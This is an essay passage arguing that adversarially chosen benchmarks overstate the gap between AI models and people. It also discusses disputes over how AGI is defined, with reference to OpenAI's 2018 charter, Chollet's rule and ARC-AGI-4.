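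New benchmarks make the remaining gap between models and people look larger than it is, because their designers look for tasks that current models fail. Suppose models can do 98 of every 100 tasks that people find easy, and someone builds a benchmark from the other two. The models will score close to zero at first, although the gap is only 2% of the tasks. A low score on such a benchmark shows that a gap exists but gives little idea of its size.

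Supporters of AI can also change what counts as general intelligence. Quattrociocchi and colleagues complain that some of them replaced a demanding idea of it with scores on standard tests or a share of paid work. The complaint is fair when someone changes the definition to fit a new model, but less fair to OpenAI's charter, which dates from 2018, long before any model came near to meeting its definition.

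Whether ARC-AGI-4 moves the goalposts will depend on whether ordinary people can do its tasks. If they can invent something worthwhile in those tasks within an hour and AI cannot, the gap is real by Chollet's rule. Most people would also fail a test of recursive self-improvement, since hardly anyone can design a better AI system. Passing that test would show an ability beyond what AGI requires.
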